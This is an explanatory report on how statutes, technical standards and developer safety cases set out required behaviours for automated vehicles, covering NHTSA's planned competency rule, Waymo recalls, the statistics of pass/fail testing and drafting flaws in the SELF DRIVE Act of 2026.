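# Where the law writes down what an AI system must be able to do: statute, technical standards or developer safety cases

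## Three places to write down a required behaviour

Safety law for automated machines covers driverless cars, medical devices that run on software and, more recently, chatbots and large AI models. Product law developed for things whose safety depended mostly on their parts and materials. When a machine perceives its surroundings and selects an action, much of its safety depends on its behaviour, such as whether a car stops for a school bus or how a chatbot answers a user who talks of suicide. If a law requires safe behaviour, someone still has to specify which behaviours count and how well the machine must perform them.

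A required behaviour can be written down in the law, a technical standard or the developer's own safety case. The law includes statutes, which a legislature passes, and regulations, which an agency makes under powers that a statute gives it. A technical standard is a detailed specification that engineers and companies agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or SAE International, the vehicle engineers' society. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the examples below come from automated driving, where all three have been used.

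### What counts as a competency

A behavioural competency is something a system must be able to do in a given kind of situation. In 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used the term in voluntary guidance, the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, and applied it to the traffic conditions a vehicle will regularly meet. The policy's examples include high-speed merging and roundabouts, and two concern emergency vehicles.

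The competencies a vehicle needs depend on its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, place and time conditions the developer built it for. A shuttle that never leaves a campus does not need to merge onto a freeway. In its guidance, NHTSA therefore asked makers to document why they treated any known competency as inapplicable.

Lawmakers can also require safety through a design rule, which prescribes a particular part, such as a brake pedal. An inspector can easily check for the part, but the rule ties the product to one way of building it. Many US vehicle rules are written for a driver with pedals and a steering wheel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), most driverless deployments so far have kept those controls and so conform. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, by contrast, requires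 member states to regulate by performance rather than design wherever appropriate.

An outcome target sets a result, such as fewer crashes than human drivers have. This is probably closest to what the public wants, but it is hard to check in advance. The Congressional Research Service notes that showing a system beats human drivers may take a very large number of miles, that each software update can change the system partway through the count, and that the vehicles run only in limited areas, which makes comparison with driving in general unreliable.

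A process duty concerns what the company does. A typical one is keeping a hazard log, which records known dangers and the company's response to each. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) separates such "process measures" from "engineering measures", meaning metrics, thresholds and test procedures. A company can keep a flawless log and still sell a car that fails to respond to sirens. A competency becomes an engineering measure once someone attaches a metric and a threshold to it.

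A car may pass every competency test on the list and still fail when two situations occur together. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies*, an industry document, treats competencies as a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment.

Three levels of driving automation, from SAE's document J3016, recur in vehicle law:

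- Level 3: the system drives in set conditions, and a person in the driver's seat must take over when it signals.
- Level 4: the system drives in set conditions and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.
- Level 5: the system drives in all conditions; nobody sells one.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task at any of these levels.

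### Who writes, who changes, who checks

| | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who checks it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature, by a new act | Courts, and any agency the act names | Whatever the act provides, such as fines, a sales ban or a right to sue |
| Regulation | An agency, within its statutory powers | The agency, usually after public consultation | The agency, or an approval authority before sale | Recall, penalties or loss of approval |
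| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body | The committee, in a new edition | A customer, a hired assessor or nobody | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives the standard force |
| Safety case | The developer | The developer, as the product or evidence changes | The developer, an outside assessor or a regulator | Nothing, unless a law or contract demands a sound case |

Despite their name, the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations that bind every manufacturer. NHTSA writes them and describes them as performance-based and objective, with precise and repeatable test procedures. To write one, the agency has to determine which aspect of performance to measure and then set a minimum level. In 2020 it warned that a standard issued too early might use the wrong metric, miss other critical factors and give an unreliable sense of security.

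A technical standard in the engineers' sense is voluntary. World trade law likewise makes compliance with a standard optional and compliance with a technical regulation compulsory, according to *The 'Standard' in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*. A standard gains force when a contract or law refers to it or, in the European Union, when it becomes a "harmonised standard" and products that meet it count as meeting the law. A US agency can write a standard into a regulation by reference, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the reference to the edition approved at the time. If the standards committee later publishes a better edition, the regulation still requires the old one until the agency updates it.

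Regulations also differ in when someone outside the company examines the product. Under self-certification, the US system for cars, the maker declares that its product complies, and no authority approves it before sale. The U.S. Code (2009) bars the sale of a new vehicle unless it meets the applicable standards and carries the maker's certification on a permanently fixed label. It also bars anyone from issuing a certification that they have reason to know, exercising reasonable care, is false or misleading. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, generally for four to eighteen months according to the Congressional Research Service, and require a recall if it finds noncompliance or a safety defect.

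The EU and the United Kingdom use type approval, in which an authority checks and approves a product type before it is sold. *What is Vehicle Type Approval?*, a guide from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes independent testing of samples and a check on "conformity of production", the maker's arrangements for keeping later vehicles the same as the approved sample.

The choice between self-certification and approval before sale affects how a regulator can write down a required behaviour. A maker that certifies its own product needs a test that it can run alone and that the agency can later repeat with the same result. An approval authority has an examiner check the product before sale, so it can more easily accept a requirement that takes judgement to apply.

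### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence in the form of test results and other records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

A safety case for an imaginary campus shuttle with a top speed of 25 km/h might claim that it will stop in time for any pedestrian who steps out ten metres or more ahead. The argument is that at 25 km/h the shuttle travels about 2 metres in the 0.3 seconds it needs to react and another 5 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it stops in about 7 metres. The evidence is a set of track measurements of reaction time and braking. A reviewer can then challenge specific assumptions, such as the braking rate. On packed snow, where braking might fall to 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 14 metres and the claim is false. The developer must then exclude snow from the shuttle's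 operational design domain, lower the top speed or weaken the claim.

The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The standard contains long lists of topics for the developer to consider but prescribes little about the vehicle. It does not require lidar (laser ranging), for instance. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the standard's panel, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." So a technical standard may govern the form of a safety case and leave the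 behaviours to the developer.

### One behaviour, four drafts

Responding to an emergency vehicle is a good test of the options because hardly anyone can say exactly what it involves, though everyone agrees that a car should do it. The four texts below are invented. The first is a sentence of statute.

> An automated driving system shall detect any emergency vehicle that is using its lights or siren, and shall give way to it safely.

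A voter can understand this wording, and it will outlast several generations of sensors. But it does not specify how soon the car must react, or what giving way means when parked cars line the kerb. A fire engine standing across the lane with its lights on is also an emergency vehicle, and the right response may be to stop or turn round. The wording also allows no margin for error, so read literally, one missed ambulance in a million is a breach. Courts or an agency would have to fill these gaps case by case. Legal economists study this trade-off as the choice between rules and standards.

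The wording of actual bills can be even looser. The U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill introduced in February, lists among its competencies the ability to "detect and respond to" objects and events, including emergency vehicles likely to be present in the system's ODD. It does not specify the response, so on a hostile reading a car could meet this requirement by honking at an ambulance.

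A regulation with a pass/fail test might run as follows.

> The test vehicle travels at 40 km/h on a straight, dry, two-lane road. A fire engine with lights and siren on approaches from 150 metres behind at 70 km/h. The test vehicle shall pull to the kerb and stop before the engine comes within 30 metres. It passes if it does so in all ten runs.

Now maker and agency can run the same test and get the same answer, but how demanding the test is depends on its numbers. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 5.6 seconds to stop, and the gap shrinks by 77 metres in that time. The test allows the gap to shrink by 120 metres, which leaves the system about five seconds to notice the engine and decide. If the engine started 110 metres behind the car, the system would have a third of a second. The pass mark is also weaker than it looks, because a system that fails one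 time in twenty would still pass all ten runs about 60% of the time.

The larger gap is the situations the test doesn't cover. A fire engine may come from ahead, cross a junction against the lights, or sit behind a lorry where no camera can see it. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a study for NHTSA, builds each test from four dimensions: the manoeuvre, the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, and any failure inside the system. Five options on each dimension would make 625 combinations. The study includes sample procedures for six behaviours, among them responding to school buses and pedestrians. It lists emergency vehicles as an event a system may meet but includes no sample procedure for them.

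In a technical standard, a committee could write the same numerical test. More often, when products vary, it would set out a method:

> The developer shall identify the emergency vehicles and responders likely to be present in the operational design domain, specify the intended response to each, set a measurable acceptance criterion for each response, and keep records of tests against that criterion.

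This draft covers the parked fire engine and the engine at the junction, provided the developer thinks of them. It suits both campus shuttles and robotaxis. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium takes much the same approach, showing developers how to break driving into elemental behaviours and derive metrics for each. But the developer now chooses the acceptance criterion, the number everyone would argue over, and a company that never adopts the standard has no obligations under it.

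The developer's safety case has to commit itself to a figure.

> Claim: Within its service area, the vehicle delays an emergency vehicle by more than ten seconds in at most one in a thousand encounters.

This is more informative than the other three because it gives a maximum failure rate and defines failure. It is also hard to prove. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without failure to support a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Few fleets will collect that many on the street between software updates, so the developer will rely partly on simulation, and somebody has to judge whether the simulated sirens and junctions resemble the real ones. Proving the claim would not show that ten seconds is acceptable to a person waiting for an ambulance. The company chose that number and, unless a law says otherwise, also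 decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### How real laws combine the levels

Legislators tend to combine statute, technical standards and safety cases, since each leaves open something that another can supply. The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced, lists competencies in the statute and allows the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, to define, modify or interpret them by regulation. It also requires the manufacturer to explain in a safety case how its vehicle meets each one. It takes its definitions of Levels 3, 4 and 5 from a technical standard, the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016. If SAE revises a definition, the Secretary has 120 days to decide whether to adopt the revision, and the 2021 wording stays unless the Secretary does so. The bill's text may change, since a member has offered a full replacement, the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to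 H.R. 7390* (2026).

The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill on driverless trucks, combines the levels differently. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which recommends its own UL 4600 for the purpose, the bill would require a performance-based safety standard, and makers would meet it with a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system. The law would set the target outcome, and the developer would work out which behaviours, such as responding to sirens, are needed to reach it.

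## The US vehicle safety agency: from a recommended list of driving competencies to a planned test standard

NHTSA published a list of things an automated car should be able to do in 2016 and has never made it binding. In March 2026 the agency began work on a rule that would require competencies and set tests for them. It can't simply copy the old list into its regulations, because section 30111 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires a federal vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and state its requirements in objective terms.

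### What "objective terms" rules out

The leading court decision on the word "objective" is *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), in which carmakers challenged an early rule on airbags and other restraints that work without any action by the passenger. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could require such restraints, but it rejected the test because the specification for the crash-test dummy left too much open, including the flexibility of its neck. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification and get different readings from the same crash. The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must rest on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

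That reading fits self-certification, which depends on tests that a manufacturer can run alone. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) applies the same condition to automated driving, requiring objective test procedures that let the manufacturer make sure the vehicle meets the standard. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

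Some driving behaviours are easier to turn into a test standard than others. "Stay stopped until the school bus turns off its red lights" would probably satisfy the Chrysler court, since instruments can record the car's speed and the state of the lights, but "give way safely" would not. Merging is an intermediate case. A standard could require a minimum gap, in seconds, to the car behind, but a car that never left the ramp would also comply.

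NHTSA also has little experience writing standards of this kind. Federal vehicle standards have mostly covered equipment, while the states license drivers. In 2026 the agency proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from the standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters, and to adapt the brake standard for those cars. These changes would remove obstacles to driverless designs but would add no test of how the car drives.

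### Ten years of voluntary lists

The 2016 policy recommended 28 behavioural competencies, which NHTSA adapted from research by California PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The list included merging, roundabouts, work zones and police officers directing traffic. A general item on obeying state and local driving laws covered the duty to stop for a school bus. Each item was a short phrase with no speed, distance or pass mark. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market in paid robotaxi rides, adopted all 28 in its 2017 safety report and added 19 of its own.

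In 2017 NHTSA replaced the policy with new guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. This was also voluntary, and NHTSA later lowered its estimate of how many companies would respond each year in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*. When the agency asked for comments on a possible safety framework in 2020, it considered competency standards premature, according to SEMA News, a trade publication for the car-parts industry.

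Industry did some of the work of making the named competencies measurable. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice shows developers how to derive metrics for elemental behaviours and has them tie competencies to the main scenarios in the system's operational design domain. The method accounts for the several behaviours a car usually performs at once, and the results feed into the developer's safety case. In a September 2026 letter listed by Targeted News Service, the consortium urged NHTSA to build on industry best practices. The method is clearly attractive for the agency because much of the vocabulary already exists, but a federal standard would have to end each developer's freedom to choose the pass mark.

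On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, NHTSA proposed a different approach, the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), or AV STEP. Companies would have joined voluntarily. According to NHTSA's summary, applicants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases and their conformance to industry standards, and participants would have reported to the agency periodically and after certain events. The agency would have set terms for each participant.

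The voluntary design had a legal advantage. Section 30111 governs standards, so assessors in a programme that companies choose to join can use judgement that a mandatory test can't allow. But AV STEP appears to have stalled. NHTSA's July 2026 summary of its automated-vehicle work over the previous year covered exemptions, crash reports, equipment standards and performance requirements, and did not mention AV STEP. The United States voted in June 2026 for UN rules that rely on a safety case, but under the Chrysler decision it would be hard to turn a reviewer's opinion that a safety case is sound into a federal standard.

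### Recalls in place of a standard

NHTSA has no competency standard, so it treats bad driving by software as a safety defect, as it would a faulty brake hose. It learns of many problems through a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up on reports under the revised order, which also covers driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

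The hardest test of this approach has been Waymo's driving around school buses. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into the company after reports that its cars were breaking traffic laws near the buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dated 10 December, Waymo said that cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.

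The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo had already updated the software by mid-November 2025, before it filed the report. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

A similar problem arose with freeway construction zones. Waymo cars had driven into them at least 13 times by June 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software could fail to recognise the construction zone or end up "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to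 *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall record.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo filed two recalls days later, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo had no lasting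 fix beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had corrected before filing.

The 2016 list, which Waymo had publicly adopted, included both work zones and police directing traffic, so the behaviours needed in these cases had already been identified. Flooded roads are easier to overlook. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car met an impassable stretch of water on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow down for standing water and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026).

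Police, fire and ambulance crews have a broader complaint, that autonomous cars get in the way at emergencies. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop this. It warned that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Morrison pointed out that crews do not bring spare people to an emergency to move a stranded car, and he planned meetings with the developers. In September the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) pressed for federal action on the same subject in a letter, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

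The recall system responded to most of these failures, sometimes within weeks, but it is much weaker at establishing that a repair has worked. NHTSA has no pass mark for stopping at school buses, so it has to judge Waymo's update largely by the incidents that follow it. Even those are hard to interpret, because nineteen violations in Austin could mean a failure rate of one in fifty or one in ten thousand, depending on how many buses the cars handled correctly.

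### The planned rule

The rule that NHTSA began in March 2026 would set pass marks. It appears as "ADS Performance Assessment" (RIN 2127-AM99) in the Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned federal rules. NHTSA expects to identify competencies that need testing and to write tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests would account for how and where each system is supposed to drive by itself. For each competency, the agency also plans metrics that predict and track safety outcomes, which suggests that it wants data from the road as well as from a test track.

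The U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in a press release of 3 September 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

The timetable looks tight. The agenda scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, a stage at which an agency asks questions and usually has no draft rule. No notice appears to have come out by early December, so the agency's questions remain unknown. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, did report a late October proposal about equipment, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only software can drive. After an advance notice, NHTSA still has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version. Congress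 could also act first by passing the SELF DRIVE Act.

Automatic emergency braking gives some idea of how long a test standard can take. It is among the easiest behaviours to test, because the car either hits the target or doesn't. NHTSA issued its final rule in 2024, requiring cars to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and gave makers until September 2029 to comply. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving that date to September 2031. Morrison said this was because the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. If the proposal goes through, the compliance date for this one behaviour will fall seven years after the final rule.

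The new rule would also shift some decisions from the states to the federal government. The agenda classes it as deregulatory, on the grounds that developers now face laws that vary from state to state. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may generally keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical. A weak federal test that displaced a stricter state requirement could therefore leave the public less protected than no federal test would.

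### Three thousand clean runs

If NHTSA writes a school-bus test, a car with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing it *n* times without a failure, assuming the runs are independent. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. It is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

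Ten clean runs give an exact upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so they are compatible with a car that fails one time in four. A hundred clean runs lower the bound to about 3%. The rule of thumb of 3,000 clean runs for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 comes from this formula, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 runs. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is not especially demanding. At that rate, if each of 3,000 robotaxis met one stopped school bus a day, the fleet would illegally pass three buses a day.

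At ten minutes each, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. Doing 3,000 runs for each of the 28 competencies from 2016 would occupy one test track for about seven years of ordinary working days, and the developer would have changed the software many times by then.

There is a second difficulty, which bears directly on the word "objective". Suppose the standard did require 3,000 runs with no failures. Whether a car passed would depend partly on luck:

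| True failure rate | Chance of passing 3,000 runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 95% |

A car ten times better than the target would still fail about a quarter of the time. The maker could pass the test and certify the car in good faith, only for the car to fail when NHTSA ran the same test. That falls far short of the certainty Morrison wants to give makers, and it is hard to reconcile with the Chrysler court's demand for identical results. A ten-run test would pass nearly every good car, but also many bad ones.

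The likely compromise is to treat a track test as proof that the car can perform a task at all, and to assess reliability by other means. Simulation can supply thousands of runs overnight. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was studying simulation as a complement to physical tests, along with augmented reality, which mixes virtual objects with real ones on the track. But the simulator would then be part of the test, so to satisfy the 1972 decision the agency would presumably have to specify it as tightly as the court wanted the dummy specified.

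The arithmetic also holds only if the test runs resemble what the car will meet on the road. Three thousand repeats of one scene on a dry track provide little evidence of how the car will handle a bus half-hidden behind a delivery van. Waymo's recalls show how easily a reasonable-looking test could miss a fault. Its cars often stopped for school buses but then drove off too soon, so they would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped. One suspected cause of the construction-zone failures was that the software gave priority to avoiding some other hazard, which would not have happened in a test with only a row of cones on an empty track.

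Developers can also tune a car to a fixed test. If the standard specifies a yellow bus parked 80 metres ahead on a straight road, the developer can practise that exact scene until the car handles it perfectly. Tuning can become fraud, as it did with the Volkswagen diesels whose software detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. But even an honest engineering team with a deadline will work first on the scenes that decide whether the car can go on sale.

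NHTSA's existing rules offer a partial answer. Where a standard requires a vehicle to perform at "any" value within a range, the agency may pick the value when it tests. A school-bus standard could cover any distance from 30 to 150 metres, any permitted speed and any time of day, and the maker would know the ranges but not the values to be tested. The requirement would stay objective, and memorising one scene would not help much. Someone would still have to choose which dimensions to vary. Varying the distance, for example, would not have caught a car that confuses a construction zone with a clear lane only when something else is happening. The agency is researching objective ways to select scenarios that reflect where a system operates.

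Software updates make all of this harder to keep current. NHTSA has met that problem in its exemption programme, which lets companies sell or deploy vehicles that do not meet every federal standard. It used to set fixed conditions for the life of the vehicle, but found this often impractical for automated cars, whose abilities and operating areas change. Since June 2025 it has set operating conditions in separate authorisations that it can revise quickly. But if a test in a safety standard stopped measuring the right thing, NHTSA would normally have to go through rulemaking again to change it.

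## The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026: competencies listed in a bill, proved by a safety case

The SELF DRIVE Act would write into federal law competencies that NHTSA has so far only recommended. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced the bill, H.R. 7390, on 5 February 2026. It would require a developer to prepare a safety case covering each competency the bill lists before anyone could sell an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. A House subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

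### Seven behaviours and a cybersecurity plan

The bill as introduced lists eight items. None includes a speed, distance, time or failure rate, so none could serve as a test without further work, though some come much closer than others.

| What the bill lists | How far a test could settle it |
|---|---|
| Perform the entire driving task within the operational design domain (ODD) and recognise its boundaries | An examiner can test recognition of a boundary; "entire" is too broad for any one test |
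| Detect vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and respond "appropriately" | Instruments can record detection; the response needs a judgement |
| Level 3: show clearly whether the system is driving, and give the person "sufficient lead time" to take over | Lead time is measurable in seconds, but the bill sets no minimum |
| Levels 4 and 5: "safely" reach a stable, stopped condition when necessary | An examiner can see that the car stopped; "safely" and "when necessary" need a judgement |
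| Detect when the conditions of the ODD no longer hold and respond "appropriately" | Largely testable, because the bill names the acceptable responses |
| Detect and respond to any relevant object or event, including emergency vehicles, emergency personnel and school buses | Instruments can record detection; the bill sets no standard for the response |
| Comply with state and local traffic law | Testable where the traffic law itself is precise |
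| A description of a cybersecurity plan | This is a document, so an inspector can only read it |

The item on leaving the ODD comes closest to a usable test. A Level 4 car must come to a stable stop, which the bill calls a minimal risk condition, and a Level 3 car may instead alert the person in the driver's seat. An examiner could send a car not designed for snow towards falling snow and check for one of those responses. But a car that stops across a fire station's doors has also come to a stable stop. The only wording that counts against such a stop is "safely", which appears in a separate item.

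"Appropriately" is harder to test with cyclists. Instruments can measure how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist, but whether a metre is appropriate at 50 km/h is a matter of opinion. A federal standard has to be objective, so NHTSA would have to replace the word with a number before it could test anything.

The item on emergency vehicles and school buses lacks even that adverb. Courts often presume that a difference in wording within one statute is deliberate, which lends some support to the hostile reading that honking at an ambulance is enough. For school buses, the traffic-law item supplies the missing standard, because state laws require drivers to stay stopped while the bus's red lights flash. Waymo's cars, which set off too early, would not have met it. Unusually for a federal requirement, what the traffic-law item demands changes when a state rewrites its traffic code,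 without any action by Congress or NHTSA.

Most of the items describe what a system "can" do, and one or two refer to its "ability". A car that stops for only nine school buses in ten still "can" comply with the law on school buses. The list therefore covers capability and leaves reliability to the safety case, in which the maker states its own acceptance criteria.

The maker also controls much of the scope, because it defines the ODD. If a company's robotaxi handles roundabouts badly, the company can exclude them, and the car then performs the entire driving task within the remaining ODD. This is a sensible safety measure if the car reliably detects roundabouts ahead. Similarly, if the ODD includes standing water, the car must respond to it as an object or event, and if not, the car must recognise that it has reached a limit and stop. Waymo's cars that slowed for floodwater and then drove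 into it would have failed either way.

The cybersecurity plan doesn't belong on the list, because it consists of a written policy and processes for finding and correcting risks, which are duties of the company. The bill still requires the maker to explain how the vehicle "meets" this item, though a vehicle can't meet a description of a plan. One of the more testable behaviours in the bill appears outside the list, in a clause on manual controls that requires a driverless car carrying people to let an occupant command it to stop and then get out safely.

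### Wrong paragraph numbers and old editions

The bill as introduced lists the competencies in paragraph (4), but two clauses about them refer to paragraph (5), which requires the Secretary of Transportation to report to Congress within four years. One of these clauses requires manufacturers to explain how their cars meet the competencies, and the other allows the Secretary to define, modify or interpret them. Read literally, neither clause applies to the competencies in paragraph (4).

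The slip is left over from an earlier draft. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, lists the proposal among 16 bills scheduled for a hearing on 13 January. In the discussion draft then before the U.S. Congress, the competencies were in paragraph (5), after a paragraph of optional contents for a safety case. The drafters removed the optional paragraph before introduction, which moved the competencies up to paragraph (4), but they did not update the references to paragraph (5).

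Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chairs the subcommittee, offered a substitute text dated 8 February. It restores the optional paragraph, so the references work again. It also fixes a worse fault in the introduced bill, which places a paragraph displacing state law after a clause on penalties without saying which existing law it amends. The substitute inserts that paragraph into section 30103, which already contains the rule on state standards.

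But the substitute has a new error in the competency it adds for Level 4 and 5 vehicles that are in testing or have human controls. The system must keep control until "the fallback-ready user" has taken over, but the bill defines a fallback-ready user as someone in a vehicle with an engaged Level 3 feature, so nobody in a Level 4 vehicle fits the definition. The January draft avoided this problem by using only "the user".

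Another problem is that readers need the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016 to know what the bill means. The bill defines terms such as "operational design domain", but directs the Secretary to use SAE's definitions for any of those terms that J3016 also defines. According to Sidley, it would be the first federal law to incorporate the SAE levels.

The Secretary must decide on an SAE revision within 120 days. The Secretary must also publish a review of whether a definition is clear and objective within 180 days of its release by SAE. If both periods start when SAE publishes a revision, the decision is due 60 days before the review that should inform it. Read literally, the review clause may not apply to revisions, because it covers definitions in the April 2021 edition, and the 180-day period for that edition ended in 2021.

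Freezing the edition still makes sense because the definition of Level 3 determines which vehicles the law covers. If the statute followed J3016 automatically, a private committee could widen or narrow a federal sales ban by publishing a new edition. The bill lets the committee propose changes and the Secretary decide whether to adopt them, which seems right, but the timetable needs redrafting.

Dates in a bill can also pass before Congress enacts it. Both versions require a final rule on a national crash database by 30 September 2026, a date that has already passed. An agency can publish a correction to a wrong cross-reference in its own regulation, but fixing one in a statute takes another act of Congress or a court willing to disregard the error.

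### Certified by the maker, read on request

A safety case under the bill must support the manufacturer's own conclusion about safety. In the introduced text, that conclusion is that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. In the substitute, the test is whether the vehicle "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". The new wording may change little, because existing law already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk.

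The safety case would have to include the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the engineering methods and hazard analyses, and an analysis of performance with the acceptance criteria "used by the manufacturer". NHTSA would have to issue a vehicle safety standard by 30 September 2027 requiring a safety case for each version of the system. If it missed that date, it would have to explain why to two congressional committees.

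Suppose a maker decides that its cars may illegally pass one in every 500 stopped school buses. In its safety case, it states that criterion, describes its simulations and track tests, and concludes that the risk is reasonable. It then certifies that the safety case is complete, under procedures that NHTSA may set, and keeps the document until the agency asks for it. NHTSA may set "objective content requirements", so it could probably require the safety case to include a failure rate for school buses. The bill does not give NHTSA power to approve the safety case before the car goes on sale, and the bill does not require the maker to publish it.

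NHTSA could do more by using the power the bill would give it to "define, modify, or interpret" the competencies by safety standard. It could replace "respond to school buses" with a test and a pass mark, much as it hopes to do in the rule it is already planning. But the power is optional and has no deadline. Until NHTSA used it, manufacturers would set their own pass marks for the behaviours named in the statute.

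The safety case could still help with enforcement. The bill keeps NHTSA's power to order recalls and adds the new requirements to the provisions that carry civil penalties. If a company had claimed one failure in 10,000 but its software was failing once in 50, it would struggle to argue that the software worked as intended. NHTSA had no such figure to hold Waymo to in the school-bus investigation.

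The bill's reporting rules would give the agency only part of the evidence for such a comparison. Makers would report serious crashes and, each quarter, the miles their systems had driven, so the agency could calculate a crash rate. These reports wouldn't show how many school buses the cars met, or how often a car illegally passed one without hitting anyone. The substitute mentions monitoring vehicles in use, investigating near-misses and checking software updates before release, but only in the optional paragraph. This is odd, because the cybersecurity plan is compulsory and Waymo's trouble was a software update that didn't fully work.

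Under the bill, a state could not prohibit the manufacture, sale or import of an automated vehicle if the manufacturer "develops" a safety case of the required kind. This protection would apply even if NHTSA had not read the safety case or did not agree with it. States would also lose the power to require their own reports on the crashes covered by the federal database.

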